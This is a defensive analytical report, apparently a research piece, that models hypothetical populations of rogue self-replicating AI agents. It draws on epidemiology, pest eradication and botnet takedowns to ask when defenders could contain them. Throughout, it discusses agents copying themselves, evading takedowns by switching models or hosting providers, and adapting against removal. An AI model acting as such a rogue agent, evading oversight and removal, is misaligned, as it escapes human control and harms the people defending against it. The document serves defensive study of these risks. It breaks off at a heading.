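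In practice they often are not, because finding one patient leads investigators to others nearby. Cauchemez and colleagues give an example in which R is 0.7 and routine surveillance detects 1% of cases. The average cluster has 3.3 cases, but the average detected cluster has 18.3, because a larger cluster is more likely to be detected. Investigators of rogue agents would face the same problem. After finding one agent, they would probably follow its payments and accounts to its relatives, so their sample would contain too many descendants.

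The researchers therefore used only the first case detected in each cluster. They applied this method to 27 clusters of swine flu variants that American officials had investigated between 2005 and 2011. For one worrying variant, H3N2v-M, pigs had infected three of the six first-detected patients, which gives an R of about 0.5. For the other variants, pigs had infected 17 of 21, which gives an R of about 0.2. With only six H3N2v-M clusters, however, the researchers could not rule out an R above one for that variant under every assumption about detection.

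Estimating R from first cases can give too low a figure if surveillance is good, because doctors may catch the original case before it infects anyone. An estimate from all cases can be too high, and *Transmission potential of influenza A/H7N9, February to May 2013, China* treats such an estimate as an upper bound because doctors are more likely to find infections within a family once they know of one. Defenders could get a rough range for rogue agents by calculating both figures.

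*Measuring the path toward malaria elimination* (Churcher, 2014) examines how to judge malaria programmes, since the number of cases can be misleading. *Researchers call for new evaluation methods to assess malaria programmes* (Davenport) explains that many programmes cannot reach zero cases because infected travellers bring the disease in from abroad. A country could have many cases despite excellent control, or few despite poor control, depending on who crosses its borders. The share of cases that are imported helps to tell these situations apart.

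Swaziland, now Eswatini, shows how the method works and how it can go wrong. *Mapping residual transmission for malaria elimination* reports that officials investigated 1,524 malaria cases between 2010 and June 2014 and classified 870 of them (57%) as imported, which implies an R of about 0.43. *Sustaining control* reports that 188 of 711 cases in 2014 alone were local, which implies an R of about 0.26.

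The fall may be real, since the country stepped up its malaria control in 2014. But officials had also changed which cases they counted as imported. At first, the patient had to have travelled to a country with malaria within the previous two weeks, but officials extended this to four weeks and later to eight. With a longer period, they count some local cases as imported, which lowers the estimate of R even if the disease spreads exactly as before.

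### Telling founders from descendants

To tell founders from descendants, investigators could check a rogue agent's notes, accounts and payments for links to a parent. This evidence can make descendants look like founders, or founders look like descendants. In the population of 50 with ten founders, suppose investigators mistake ten of the 40 descendants for founders because they have upgraded to a new model. The share of founders would appear to be 40% instead of 20%, which gives an R of 0.6 instead of 0.8. The investigators would also think that 20 founders were arriving per generation instead of ten, and might put too much effort into stopping them.

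Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and count founders as descendants, because the people who start founders may download a popular harness with notes that other rogue agents have used. If investigators misclassify half of the ten founders this way, their estimate of R rises to 0.9. Founders may also be easier to catch because they lack experience. If investigators were twice as likely to catch a founder as a descendant, a third of their sample would be founders, and they would estimate R at 0.67.

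Kucharski, Mills and colleagues used the dates when patients fell ill to separate infections caught from animals from those caught from people (*Distinguishing Between Reservoir Exposure and Human-to-Human Transmission for Emerging Pathogens*, 2014). Server records could supply start dates for rogue agents, which might help distinguish copies from founders and upgrades. If many unrelated agents started in the week after a release, most were probably founders or upgrades. A copy should start while its parent is active.

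Even if every agent is correctly classified as a founder or a descendant, using the share of descendants as R gives the wrong answer when the population is growing or shrinking. The share of descendants in the next generation equals R times the current population divided by the next generation's population. In the example where the inflow grows by 10% per generation, 27% of agents are founders, so this method gives an R of 0.73. Multiplying that by the population's growth factor of 1.1 gives the true value of 0.8.

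The simple method can never give an R above one, because the share of founders cannot be negative. When R is above one, descendants eventually outnumber founders so heavily that the estimate approaches one and stays there. Cauchemez and colleagues note that during the 2009 flu pandemic, none of the detected human cases had a link to the pigs from which the virus came. Defenders who find almost no founders should therefore be worried, because the rogue population might be able to sustain itself without new ones.

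Even a sample of 100 captured agents would leave R quite uncertain. If 20 of them were founders, the 95% confidence interval for R would run from about 0.71 to 0.87. Each founder would add about 3.5 agents to the steady level at the lower end of that range and about 7.5 at the upper end.

An average R can also hide one strong lineage among many weak ones. In *Estimating spatiotemporally varying malaria reproduction numbers in a near elimination setting*, Routledge, Romero Chevéz and colleagues (2018) estimated a separate R for each confirmed malaria case in El Salvador from 2010 to 2016. A similar analysis of rogue agents might reveal that a lineage was about to establish itself, even if it had not yet affected the average.

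### What it takes to eradicate a pest

Pest controllers have long had to choose between eliminating a population and holding it down. Bomford and O'Brien explain their 1995 criteria for this choice in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*. Under these criteria, eradication is possible only if hunters can remove animals faster than they breed at every population density, no new animals arrive, and every animal that can breed is at risk. It is worth attempting only if people can also detect the last survivors, the benefits justify the cost, and the public supports the campaign. When Bomford and O'Brien wrote, nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate pest from any continent.

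The density requirement matters because R tends to rise as a population shrinks. Hunters took 12 years to remove the goats from Raoul Island, off New Zealand. The survivors of each year's hunt learned to avoid people and dogs, and having fewer goats left more food for each, which allowed them to double their birth rate. Finding the last goat took 1,000 days of hunting on an island of less than 30 square kilometres. Defenders might similarly remove most rogue agents easily and then find that R among the rest was close to one.

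Most successful eradications have taken place on islands, where few new animals can arrive. Scotland eradicated an isolated population of fewer than 5,000 muskrats, but campaigns failed in continental Europe, where muskrats were widespread. Britain also failed to eradicate mink, which breed more slowly than muskrats but travel much further. New arrivals can also undo a success. Of the 27 successful programmes against insects that California counted, 15 targeted the same species, the oriental fruit fly.

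People introduce some of the new arrivals. Bomford and O'Brien suspect that eradicating feral cats is impossible wherever people keep cats as pets. In Australia, recreational hunters are thought to have released goats so they could hunt them. Rogue AI has close parallels to both cases, since millions of people can lawfully run open models and some may release agents on purpose. As long as capable weights are available to download, a campaign to eradicate rogue agents does not meet the requirement that there be no new arrivals.

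Keeping arrivals out can cost almost as much each year as removing the original population. Baiting to clear foxes from Yathong Nature Reserve in New South Wales cost A$18,000. Baiting around its edges to stop foxes returning cost about A$16,000 a year, and some still got in.

In New Zealand, Landcare Research's *Eradication or control to zero density on near-shore islands?* considers zero density as a less demanding goal for islands that pests can keep reaching. This goal requires either that no animals arrive or that trappers catch them before they breed. In the source–sink model, catching every founder before it copies itself brings R to zero, so the population consists only of founders that have just arrived. Zero density is difficult to achieve. In simulations of Resolution Island, the chance of maintaining it reached 90% when the researchers halved both immigration and population growth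 and doubled trapping success.

### The screwworm barrier

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. Since the 1950s, American officials have fought it by releasing sterile males, because a wild female that mates with one produces no viable offspring. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) dates the fly's eradication from the United States to 1966. Yet the country recorded 95,000 cases in 1972, according to The Daily Beast's *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*. The fly still lived in Mexico and could cross the border.

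The United States and its partners then targeted the source of the flies by pushing the established populations south through Mexico and Central America (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). After that, they maintained a barrier of sterile flies in Panama's Darién region. A factory in Pacora, in another part of Panama, made about 20 million sterile pupae a week for the barrier and could make 100 million in an emergency. Panama had only about 25 cases a year. The Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* cites an official estimate that American spending on the programme saved the US cattle industry $2.3 billion a year.

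The barrier failed in 2023. *New World Screwworm Outbreak in Central America and Mexico*, from the American animal health agency APHIS, reports more than 6,500 cases in Panama that year. The fly then spread north and reached Texas in June 2026. According to KEDT, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization lists increased animal movement, illegal livestock trade, environmental pressures, and gaps in surveillance and response among the causes. In the model, animal movement and illegal trade raise the inflow, and gaps in the response raise R.

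By 29 November, officials had confirmed 191 infested animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 104 of them that month. There were only four new cases in August and three in September, but an entomologist quoted in Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) thinks heat and drought were killing the flies. R had probably fallen for a reason that had little to do with the campaign, and it rose again when the weather cooled.

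The case counts do not show how many flies came from Mexico and how many hatched in the United States, which matters for policy. Mexico has more than 1,500 active cases, and some ranchers want the government to halt cattle imports, which would reduce the inflow. The US Department of Agriculture has refused and is relying largely on sterile flies and controls on animal movement within the country, which reduce R.

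The campaign also shows why R may not stay constant as a population grows. Factories in Panama and Mexico produce about 200 million sterile flies a week, compared with an official figure of about 500 million (Equine Disease Communication Center, 2025) for the eradication campaigns of the 1960s and 1970s. Sandra Leyendecker, a regional director at the Texas Animal Health Commission, told Texas Public Radio that there were enough flies for one area but not for several. A new factory in Texas, costing about $600 million, should open in April and could eventually add 300 million a week.

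A similar shortage could turn a stable rogue population into a growing one. Suppose a security team removes a third of all rogue agents before they copy themselves, but can remove no more than 100 per generation. Each remaining agent leaves 1.2 successors, so R is 0.8 as long as the team can keep up. With ten founders per generation, the population settles at 50, and with 59 it settles at 295. With 61, it passes 300, where the team reaches its limit, and then grows without bound. A temporary surge that pushed the population above 550 would also lead to unbounded growth, even if the inflow then returned to ten founders per generation.

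### Malaria elimination despite imported cases

Many countries have kept malaria from re-establishing itself for years while travellers continued to bring it in. *A sticky situation* describes data from 30 countries that had eliminated malaria or were trying to. They recorded 249,250 imported cases and only 4,993 local ones. The estimates of R averaged about 0.04, and about 85% of them were below 0.01. At an R of 0.04, 25 imported cases lead to about one local case in total, compared with 100 at an R of 0.8.

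These countries succeeded despite a large inflow because their R was extremely low. Poor records do not seem to explain the low R. Countries probably report fewer than half of their imported cases, perhaps only a sixth, so the true R may be even lower.

Malaria specialists sometimes consider the disease eliminated even though cases still occur. *How absolute is zero?* defines elimination as ending the transmission that would continue without imported infections. By that standard, a rogue population of 50 agents with an R of 0.8 would count as eliminated, because it would die out without new founders. The same paper questions whether it is sensible to declare elimination when imported cases often lead to local ones. *The Epidemiology of Imported Malaria in Taiwan between 2002–2013* defines elimination as the absence of local transmission, which health services must keep working to maintain.

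A regional programme sharply reduced the number of malaria cases entering Swaziland from neighbouring countries, mainly Mozambique. After it ended, Swaziland's cases rose from 626 in 2012 to 962 in 2013, and the country missed its target of eliminating malaria by 2015. Sturrock, Roberts and colleagues (2015) warn in *Tackling Imported Malaria* that imported infections can sustain transmission and cause resurgences.

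Defenders against rogue AI would find it hard to match the success of the 30 countries. Most people without immunity who catch malaria develop a fever, and these countries investigate every case they detect. A rogue agent that pays its bills and avoids attention shows no comparable symptom. Doctors also already know how to treat most of the parasites that travellers bring in, while a founder with a new model may have abilities that defenders have not seen before. Defenders would also have a much smaller margin for error, because an R of 0.8 would have to rise by only a quarter to reach one, while an R of 0.04 would have to rise 25-fold.

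## How the timing of releases interacts with the timing of takedowns

In the source–sink model, defenders remove the same share of agents in every generation. But police and companies often prepare for months before acting against a criminal network, remove as much as they can in a day or two, and then start preparing again. A rogue population could multiply between such takedowns, and a new model released in the meantime could make it multiply faster.

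### Takedowns as pulses

Suppose each takedown removes a fraction f of all rogue agents, and the survivors grow at a constant rate r until the next takedown, T days later. One full cycle multiplies the population by

(1 − f) × e^(rT).

The share of agents that survive a takedown, multiplied by the factor by which they grow before the next one, gives the population's change over one cycle. If this product is below one, the population shrinks each cycle and eventually dies out.

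*Persistence of n-Species Lotka-Volterra Models with Periodic Pulses* (Courcelle, MacDonald and Patel, 2026) studies populations that people cut back at regular intervals, such as tumour cells under chemotherapy and crop pests under spraying. The paper cites a proof by Jin and colleagues that the same condition applies when crowding slows a population's growth. Crowding limits how large a population can become, but has little effect when the population is close to dying out.

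In a hypothetical example, defenders remove 95% of rogue agents every 30 days, and the population doubles every 10 days. It grows eightfold between takedowns, so each takedown leaves 40% as many agents as there were at the start of the cycle. Then two new models come out. Agents that upgrade to the first double every 7.5 days, and those that upgrade to the second double every 6 days.

| Doubling time | Growth in 30 days | Population after one cycle | Longest takedown interval that prevents growth |
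|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8-fold | 40% | 43 days |
| 7.5 days | 16-fold | 80% | 32 days |
| 6 days | 32-fold | 160% | 26 days |

After five cycles, 10,000 agents would shrink to about 100 at the first doubling time and about 3,300 at the second, but grow to about 105,000 at the third. Takedowns remove the same share of agents in all three cases, so defenders who judged them by that share would not notice when the takedowns stopped shrinking the population.

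Defenders could respond to the second release by running takedowns at least every 26 days, or by removing about 97% of agents each time instead of 95%. Halving the share of agents that survive gives defenders one extra doubling time before the next takedown is due. As models get better and the doubling time falls, the same reduction in survivors adds fewer days.

Smaller takedowns can work just as well if they are more frequent. Removing 78% of agents every 15 days has the same long-run effect as removing 95% every 30 days, and so does removing about 9.5% every day. Frequent small takedowns also keep the population from growing as large in between. They may be easier too, because the last few per cent of agents are probably the hardest to find. But every operation, whatever its size, takes work such as obtaining warrants and coordinating several countries.

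A single takedown could be enough if rogue agents depend on one another, because a cooperating population declines once it falls below a critical size. In the earlier example based on Crawley and Tanaka's work, that size was 463, and a better AI model lowered it to about 90. Against a population of 5,000, a takedown would have to remove about 91% of agents before that model's release and about 98% after it. Crawley and Tanaka recommend re-estimating the critical size for each new generation of models. Otherwise, a takedown that takes months to prepare could be too small by the time it happens.

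### When founders arrive between takedowns

The effect of new founders depends on when they arrive in the cycle. Suppose that 100 join in each cycle, that the population doubles every 10 days, and that defenders still remove 95% of it every 30 days. If all 100 arrive just after a takedown, they have 30 days to multiply. The population just before each takedown, P, then settles where

P = 8 × (0.05 × P + 100),

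which gives about 1,333 agents. If the founders arrive just before a takedown instead, they add only 100 to the peak, and defenders remove 95 of them almost at once. The equation becomes P = 8 × 0.05 × P + 100, and the peak is about 167.

The peaks differ by a factor of eight, which is the growth over one cycle. The averages over the whole cycle differ more, at about 560 agents compared with 28. A shorter doubling time widens the gap between the peaks, which are 8,000 and 500 agents when the doubling time is 7.5 days.

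If many founders arrive soon after a release, defenders should schedule a takedown shortly after it rather than shortly before. Police already consider timing when they act against services that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home connection with traffic. They usually act around Christmas, when more people play online games and attacks increase (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, *Assessing the Aftermath*, 2025).

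The size of the inflow also affects how often defenders need to act. *Pareto-efficient biological pest control enable high efficacy at small costs* (2016) models a farmer who fights a crop pest by releasing infected members of the same species. When low or moderate numbers of healthy pests migrate into the field, one release early in the season is enough. When many arrive, two or three releases work better and can halve the pest's biomass in 25% less time without reducing the farmer's profit.

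All of this assumes that a takedown removes new founders as easily as it removes older agents. But defenders may need time to learn how to find agents that run a new model, so a takedown right after a release could miss most of them.

### The delay before defenders can remove agents on a new model

Suppose every rogue agent upgrades to each new model on its release date, and defenders take L days from then to become able to reliably detect and remove agents built on it. The population doubles every 10 days for those L days, then halves every 10 days until the next release.

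If L is 45 days, the population grows for 45 days after each release and then takes another 45 to shrink back to its earlier size. The break-even release interval, S, is therefore 90 days.

| Release interval | Days of growth | Days of decline | Population after each interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 45 | 15 | 8 times as large |
| 90 days | 45 | 45 | unchanged |
| 120 days | 45 | 75 | one-eighth as large |

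Even at break-even, the population grows about 23-fold after each release before it starts to shrink, so 1,000 agents become nearly 23,000.

If the population doubles every d days during the delay and halves every h days afterwards, the break-even interval is

S = L × (1 + h/d).

Removing agents twice as fast, so that the population halves every five days, would lower the break-even interval from 90 days to 67.5. But no speed of removal can lower it below L, the time defenders need to learn to find agents running a new model. If useful new models arrive at intervals shorter than L, the population never shrinks.

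Cadotte proves a related result about changing conditions. In his earlier example, alternating between two sets of defences doubles the population every generation, although either set alone would end it. In a less extreme version, where every agent leaves some successors of both types, alternating every generation still roughly doubles the population. But if each set of defences stays in place for at least two generations, the population shrinks by at least 19% per generation in the long run, though it can still grow briefly after a change. A new release also changes the conditions, and the population can likewise grow for a while after each release and still decline overall if the releases are far enough apart.

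The delay also limits how many takedowns can fit between two releases. Suppose releases are 49 days apart, the population doubles every 10 days, and a takedown removes 95% of agents but works only after L has passed. Without takedowns, the population would grow about 30-fold between releases. If L is 45 days, defenders have time for one takedown, and the population at the next release is still about 1.5 times as large as at the previous release. If L is 20 days, they could act on days 20 and 45, and the population would fall by more than 90% between releases.

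### Comparing the delay with the release interval in 2026

Open models set a new record on Epoch AI's capability index about every seven weeks between January and May 2026. If releases come every 49 days and the population's doubling and halving times are equal, the population shrinks overall only if L is below about 24 days. If L were 45 days, the population would grow for 45 days and shrink for four, ending up about 17 times as large by each new release. To cancel that growth by removing agents faster, defenders would have to halve the population every 21 hours during those four days.

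The result is very different if L is short. Palisade's researchers cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If defenders also took ten days to learn to find and remove agents on a new model, the population would fall by about 87% between releases. An L of ten days and an L of 45 days both seem possible, so the model cannot predict whether a rogue population would have grown or shrunk at the pace of releases in 2026.

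The release interval, S, is also uncertain because it depends on which releases matter. The highest score among open models rose by 3.4 points in 83 days. At that rate, if an upgrade helps an agent survive only when the new model is at least four points better, S is about 98 days, just above the break-even interval for an L of 45 days. If two points are enough, S is 49 days.

A new model might also help agents even if it is no better than their current one. If defenders recognise agents by patterns in their models' behaviour, such as typical phrasing or the usual order of steps, switching to any unfamiliar model could restart the delay. Prominent open models came out about every two weeks in 2026. If each release restarted the delay, L would have to be below a week.

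When releases are irregular, the average interval between them is a poor guide to population growth. Epoch AI's three record-setting models came out 70 and 13 days apart. Suppose L, the time defenders take to catch up with a new model, is 30 days. With equal gaps of 41.5 days, the population would have grown for 60 of the 83 days and shrunk for 23, ending up 13 times as large. With the actual gaps, it would have grown for 43 days and shrunk for 40, ending up only about 1.2 times as large. The growth periods would have been shorter in total because the third model came out before defenders had caught up with the second, so the two delays partly overlapped.

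But releases that come close together can also produce a higher peak. After the 13-day gap, the population would have kept growing for another 30 days and become almost 20 times as large, compared with eight times for evenly spaced releases. Cadotte shows how much the order of good and bad periods can matter. In his example, random conditions double reproduction in half of the generations and halve it in the other half. The population never reaches three times its starting size within two generations if the two conditions alternate, but it does so half the time if the first generation's condition carries over to the second.

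For an L of 45 days, the break-even interval would stay above seven weeks even if few agents upgraded. It would fall from 90 days if every agent upgraded at each release to about 80 if only half did, and to about 57 if only a tenth did. The agents that upgrade multiply so much during the delay that they soon make up for those that don't.

The release interval is the only input to these calculations for which there are any measurements. The doubling time, the share of agents that a takedown removes, the speed of removal and L are unknown for rogue AI agents. The closest evidence on recovery comes from criminal software and services.

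### How criminal services have recovered

Emotet was a network of infected computers that sent spam and sold access to its victims. According to Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken*, police from eight countries took control of its infrastructure in January 2021. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that officials then uninstalled the malware from all infected computers on 25 April. Duncan reports in *Emotet Returns* (2021) that a few leftover emails went out in the weeks after the January takedown, but that he saw no new activity until 15 November.

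Emotet returned almost ten months after the takedown with help from another criminal network. Security Affairs' *Operation Reacharound* reports that on the evening of 14 November, researchers saw computers infected with another malware, Trickbot, try to download a file that turned out to be Emotet. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues note that Trickbot had itself survived a serious attempt to disrupt it in October 2020. The people behind the Conti ransomware seem to have played a large part in the revival. In this report's terms, officials had removed nearly all of the Emotet population, but founders later arrived from a source they had failed to eliminate.

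Lumma Stealer recovered much faster. This malware steals passwords and private files, and its developers rent it to other criminals. In May 2025, police and companies seized or blocked about 2,300 of its web domains. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that Lumma's infrastructure was growing again within weeks. The number of accounts it targeted among Trend Micro's customers dipped only slightly in May and returned to its usual level during June and July.

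Lumma's main developer gave his version of events on a criminal forum on 24 May. He said that officials could not seize his server because it was in a country outside their reach, so they broke into it, probably through a flaw in its remote management system, and twice erased its disks, including the backups. His team then claimed to have restored access and disabled the vulnerable system.

Later that year, someone published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Trend Micro saw Lumma's activity fall markedly as customers moved to rival malware, then rise again from the week of 20 October. Exposing a few people seems to have disrupted Lumma more than seizing thousands of domains did, although that effect was also temporary.

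The best measurements come from Vu and colleagues, who studied two waves of takedowns of "booters", services that sell denial-of-service attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. They tracked the services weekly, logged visits to the seized websites, and compared four datasets on attacks.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 December 2022 | 5 May 2023 |
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
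| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Domains registered in the US | 88% | 69% |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | 20–40% fewer, for about six weeks | no clear effect |

Nine of the 11 services in the second wave had already lost a domain in the first. The median time between registering a new domain and returning online fell from eight hours in the first wave to one hour in the second. Many services changed only the ending of their address, for example from .com to .net.

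After the first wave of takedowns, services that quickly returned on new domains received 80–90% fewer visits than they had on their old ones. The number of attacks recovered anyway, mostly because small new services opened. The two largest services, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves.

The true effect of the first wave may be smaller than the table suggests, because attacks often fall around Christmas even without a takedown, and two of the four datasets showed a statistically significant drop at Christmas 2021. An earlier operation, in December 2018, also reduced attacks for only a few weeks. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) found that one service seized then was back among the world's million most visited websites within three days, under a domain its operators had registered in advance. The seizures closed the websites where customers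 ordered attacks, but probably left online the misconfigured computers that the services used to carry them out.

The pulse model helps explain why the two waves of takedowns did not suppress the market. The first wave hit 48 services, half of those operating at the time, and 23 did not return, so it permanently closed roughly a quarter of all services. The remaining services needed to grow by only about a third to make up the loss, and they had 142 days before the second wave. Attacks returned to their earlier level after about six weeks, so police would have had to act more than three times as often to keep them down.

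Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that police should push the booter market back repeatedly, since no single operation is likely to end it. Even a reduction of a few weeks helps if it comes when attacks would otherwise be most common.

Vu and colleagues mention two other cases. The ransomware service LockBit resurfaced one week after an international operation against it. Conficker, one of the largest networks of infected computers, was still on millions of machines years after defenders cut it off from its operators.

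### How closely rogue agents resemble these services

People were behind nearly all of these recoveries. They bought new domains, restored servers and persuaded other criminals to help. The Lumma takedown erased its developers' disks, but they could rebuild from somewhere it had not reached. A rogue population with no human owner would have to regrow from its surviving agents, so a takedown that removed every agent could end it. But published weights and harnesses would still be available, and anyone could use them to start again, much as Emotet returned.

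Most of the takedowns also targeted something central, such as a server or domain that customers or infected computers had to contact. Rogue agents that depend on one company's model have a similar weakness, but agents that run their own weights could each carry on if defenders removed the others. Conficker is a closer comparison for these agents, though a surviving agent would not need orders, which the remaining infected computers could no longer receive.

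Takedowns can discourage human operators. In messages collected by Vu and colleagues, one operator called his income "risky and unsustainable" the day after the first wave of takedowns, and others offered their code for sale or looked for ordinary programming work. Nothing suggests that the threat of prison would deter an AI agent, although it might deter the people who launch agents. Police also ran fake booter websites that warned anyone who registered, but visits to these sites fell sharply within about a week.

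A rogue agent that earns money from online jobs could lose its reputation and regular clients when it has to open new accounts, just as the booters lost most of their visitors. An agent that steals cryptocurrency would not have this problem, because it has no customers.

Recovery speed is harder to compare. Booter services returned within a day or two because operators could buy a domain in minutes and point it at equipment they still controlled. In Palisade's experiments, an agent needed less than an hour to copy itself to a new machine, but the researchers had given it the address of a vulnerable one. Rogue agents that had to find vulnerable machines themselves might need much longer to regain their numbers than a booter needs to reopen its website.

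Both kinds of population could become harder to remove after each takedown. The share of seized booter domains registered in the United States fell between the two waves. Lumma's operators moved away from Cloudflare, an American company, and began using more data centres in Russia, where providers may be less willing to cooperate with foreign police. Takedowns also seem to drive out the least committed operators first, so those who remain are more likely to return after the next one. In the pulse model, these changes reduce f, the share of the population that each takedown removes.

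A small group of agents that are hard to remove can regrow a population that takedowns had been shrinking. Suppose that 1% of a population of 10,000 use uncooperative providers, and that each takedown removes 60% of these agents and 95% of the rest. If takedowns happen every 30 days and the agents double every 10 days, the population falls to about 4,300 after one cycle and 2,600 after two. It then rises to 3,900 after the third and exceeds 10,000 after the fourth, when nearly all of the agents are hard to remove. Defenders who saw only the first two cycles would think that the takedowns were working.

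Agents that evade defenders may also multiply more slowly, because providers that don't cooperate with defenders might charge more or offer fewer graphics cards. If the population of these agents doubled every 20 days instead of every 10, it would grow by only 13% per cycle and reach about 340 after ten cycles.

Courcelle and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their model of cancer. When resistant and sensitive cells grew equally fast, chemotherapy that was strong or frequent enough killed both kinds, but a range of weaker schedules left only the resistant cells. When resistant cells grew half as fast, they disappeared under most schedules because the sensitive cells outcompeted them. The same could happen among rogue agents if they compete for the same computers or customers, but they would compete little if defenders had already made the population small.

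### Whether defenders can use new models to shorten the delay

Defenders can use a new open model from the day of its release. They could run it in popular harnesses, record how the resulting agents behave online, and look for the same behaviour elsewhere before many rogue agents have upgraded. They could sometimes start earlier. For example, Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before publishing the weights. If those 12 days reduced L from 45 days to 33, the break-even release interval would fall from 90 days to 66.

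Defenders can also use the best closed models, which are several months ahead of open ones. If one of these models leaked, defenders could lose both the early warning and the lead in ability.

Good models do not guarantee quick detection. OpenAI had them and was still slow to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. A more capable model might also help agents hide, and nobody has measured whether a typical release helps the agents or their pursuers more.

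Even with perfect detection, defenders would still need time to remove the agents. Vu and colleagues note that taking down a website involves gathering evidence, legal procedures and paperwork, and that criminals can often set up new domains and hosting within hours or days. Suppose 25 of the 45 days in L go to learning how to find the agents and 20 to legal and administrative work. If better models halved the first part, L would be 32.5 days and the break-even interval 65 days, which is still longer than the seven weeks between record-setting open models. To lower the break-even interval to seven weeks without speeding up the legal and administrative work, defenders would have to spend only four or five days learning how to find the agents.

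Defenders could avoid part of the delay by tracking the accounts, payment methods and servers that an agent keeps when it upgrades, but this would not help against founders.

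## How inflow speeds adaptation in a small population

Defenders who keep a rogue population small lose some of the benefit if new models bring in improvements that the population would otherwise have to evolve. Comparing how long the population would wait for an improvement to evolve with how long it would wait for one to arrive in a new model shows how much they lose.

### The wait for a useful variant

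Suppose one copy in 100,000 carries a change that would let its lineage grow despite the current defences. A population of 1,000 agents that roughly replaces itself makes about 1,000 copies per generation, so such a change appears about once every 100 generations. Many lineages that carry it will still die out by chance while they are small. If one in five establishes itself, the population waits about 500 generations on average for a success. In general, when successes are rare, the wait is about

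1 / (population size × chance of a useful variant per copy × chance that it establishes).

With 100 agents instead of 1,000, the wait is about 5,000 generations.

A shrinking population may not have that long. If the replication number, R, is 0.8, then 1,000 agents and their descendants make only about 4,000 copies before the last one disappears. The chance that one of those copies starts a lasting lineage is about 0.8%. A million agents declining at the same rate would make about 4 million copies, and the chance would be over 99.9%. When adaptation saves a declining population, biologists call it evolutionary rescue.

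In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013) exposed hundreds of bacterial populations to different doses of streptomycin. Every treated population shrank at first, and those that shrank least were the most likely to recover. A population's starting size and genetic diversity also affected whether it survived and became resistant.

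Small populations do not always adapt more slowly, though. In *Bottleneck size and selection level reproducibly impact evolution of antibiotic resistance*, researchers cut bacterial populations back by different amounts under stronger or weaker antibiotic treatment. Mild cuts favoured resistance under strong treatment, as the formula would suggest, but severe cuts favoured it under weak treatment. When both the treatment and the cuts were mild, fast-growing variants with little resistance took over. A takedown might similarly clear away fast-growing rogue agents and leave room for a slower-growing lineage that hides better.

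### Weights, notes and the chance of a useful change

The chance of a useful variant differs greatly between an agent's weights and its notes. An agent normally passes on its weights by copying a file. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that these copies are exact, so the weights cannot evolve no matter how many copies there are.

Hintze also studied tiny language models, with about a million parameters, that reproduce by writing out the program that trains their offspring. Mistakes in the writing act as mutations. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, and the other 17 all had mistakes that stopped them from reproducing. For example, one mistake changed the name of the file where the program saved the new model, so the surrounding software could not find the model. When he added text that the program never ran, mistakes in that text did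 pass to later generations.

A model can also teach its offspring by generating training data for them. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained language models, and each copy needed billions of tokens and days of computing. He thinks the method is currently infeasible for large models. A hunted population might still adjust its weights by fine-tuning.

An agent's deliberate changes to its notes and harness may be useful far more often than one time in 100,000. If one copy in 100 carried a useful change, even a population of 100 agents would wait only about five generations, and new models would barely speed up this kind of adaptation.

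In Lo and Zhao's model, agents adapt fastest by testing variants of themselves, but extra variants help less on hard problems. If agents judge their variants by the wrong measure, more testing only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. A rogue agent faces this difficulty whenever it tries to get better at avoiding removal, because the only fully reliable test is to try the change against real defenders, and an agent that fails is removed.

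Harris models a population in which each AI designs its successors and humans decide how much computing power each design gets. He proves that if success has an upper bound and every AI has at least some minimum chance of reproducing an exact copy of itself, the population converges on the most successful design it can reach. Rogue agents that cannot train stronger weights can reach only the designs that their current weights support, so a new release extends their range.

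### Waiting for a new model

Now suppose a better model comes out every 10 generations and each release brings one founder. If each founder has the same 20% chance of establishing a lineage, the average wait for a success is 50 generations. The wait is the same for 1,000 agents as for 100, because neither the developer's release schedule nor a founder's chances depend on population size.

A population can adapt by both routes at once. The table gives the average wait in generations.

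| Population | Own variants only | New models only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 50 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 45 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 49.5 |

Cutting the population from 100,000 agents to 10,000 makes the wait for adaptation more than five times as long, but cutting it from 1,000 to 100 adds only about four generations. Defenders would still have reason to make the second cut, since fewer agents do less damage.

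These numbers depend on how long a generation lasts. In early 2026 a record-setting open model came out about every seven weeks, so ten generations per release would mean about five days per generation. In Palisade's replication tests, an agent needed less than an hour to copy itself. If a generation lasted one hour, nearly 1,200 generations would pass between releases. The average wait for a successful new model would still be about eight months, but 1,000 agents would need three weeks to find a useful variant of their own, and 100 agents would need about seven months. New models matter most to populations that are small, copy themselves slowly, or need an ability that better notes cannot provide.

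Founders that run old models help much less. They can keep up a population's numbers, which ecologists call demographic rescue. *Immigration allows population persistence and maintains genetic diversity despite an attempted experimental extinction* (2024) describes a population that survived this way while researchers tried to wipe it out. *Ecological and Evolutionary Implications of Microbial Dispersal* adds that arrivals can speed up adaptation by enlarging a population, which increases its number of mutations. This would have little effect in a very small population. If ten founders per generation sustain 50 agents at an R of 0.8, those agents make about 40 copies per generation. If one copy in 100,000 is a useful variant, they would wait about 12,500 generations for a success.

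So most of the effect comes from the quality of the arrivals. In a summary for the American Physical Society, Rozenfeld describes a mathematical model in which individuals move from a favourable environment to a hostile one. In that model, the first individual adapted to the hostile environment had usually acquired its mutation before moving. New AI models are an extreme case, because a developer does all the training before anyone starts running a founder.

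### When residents upgrade

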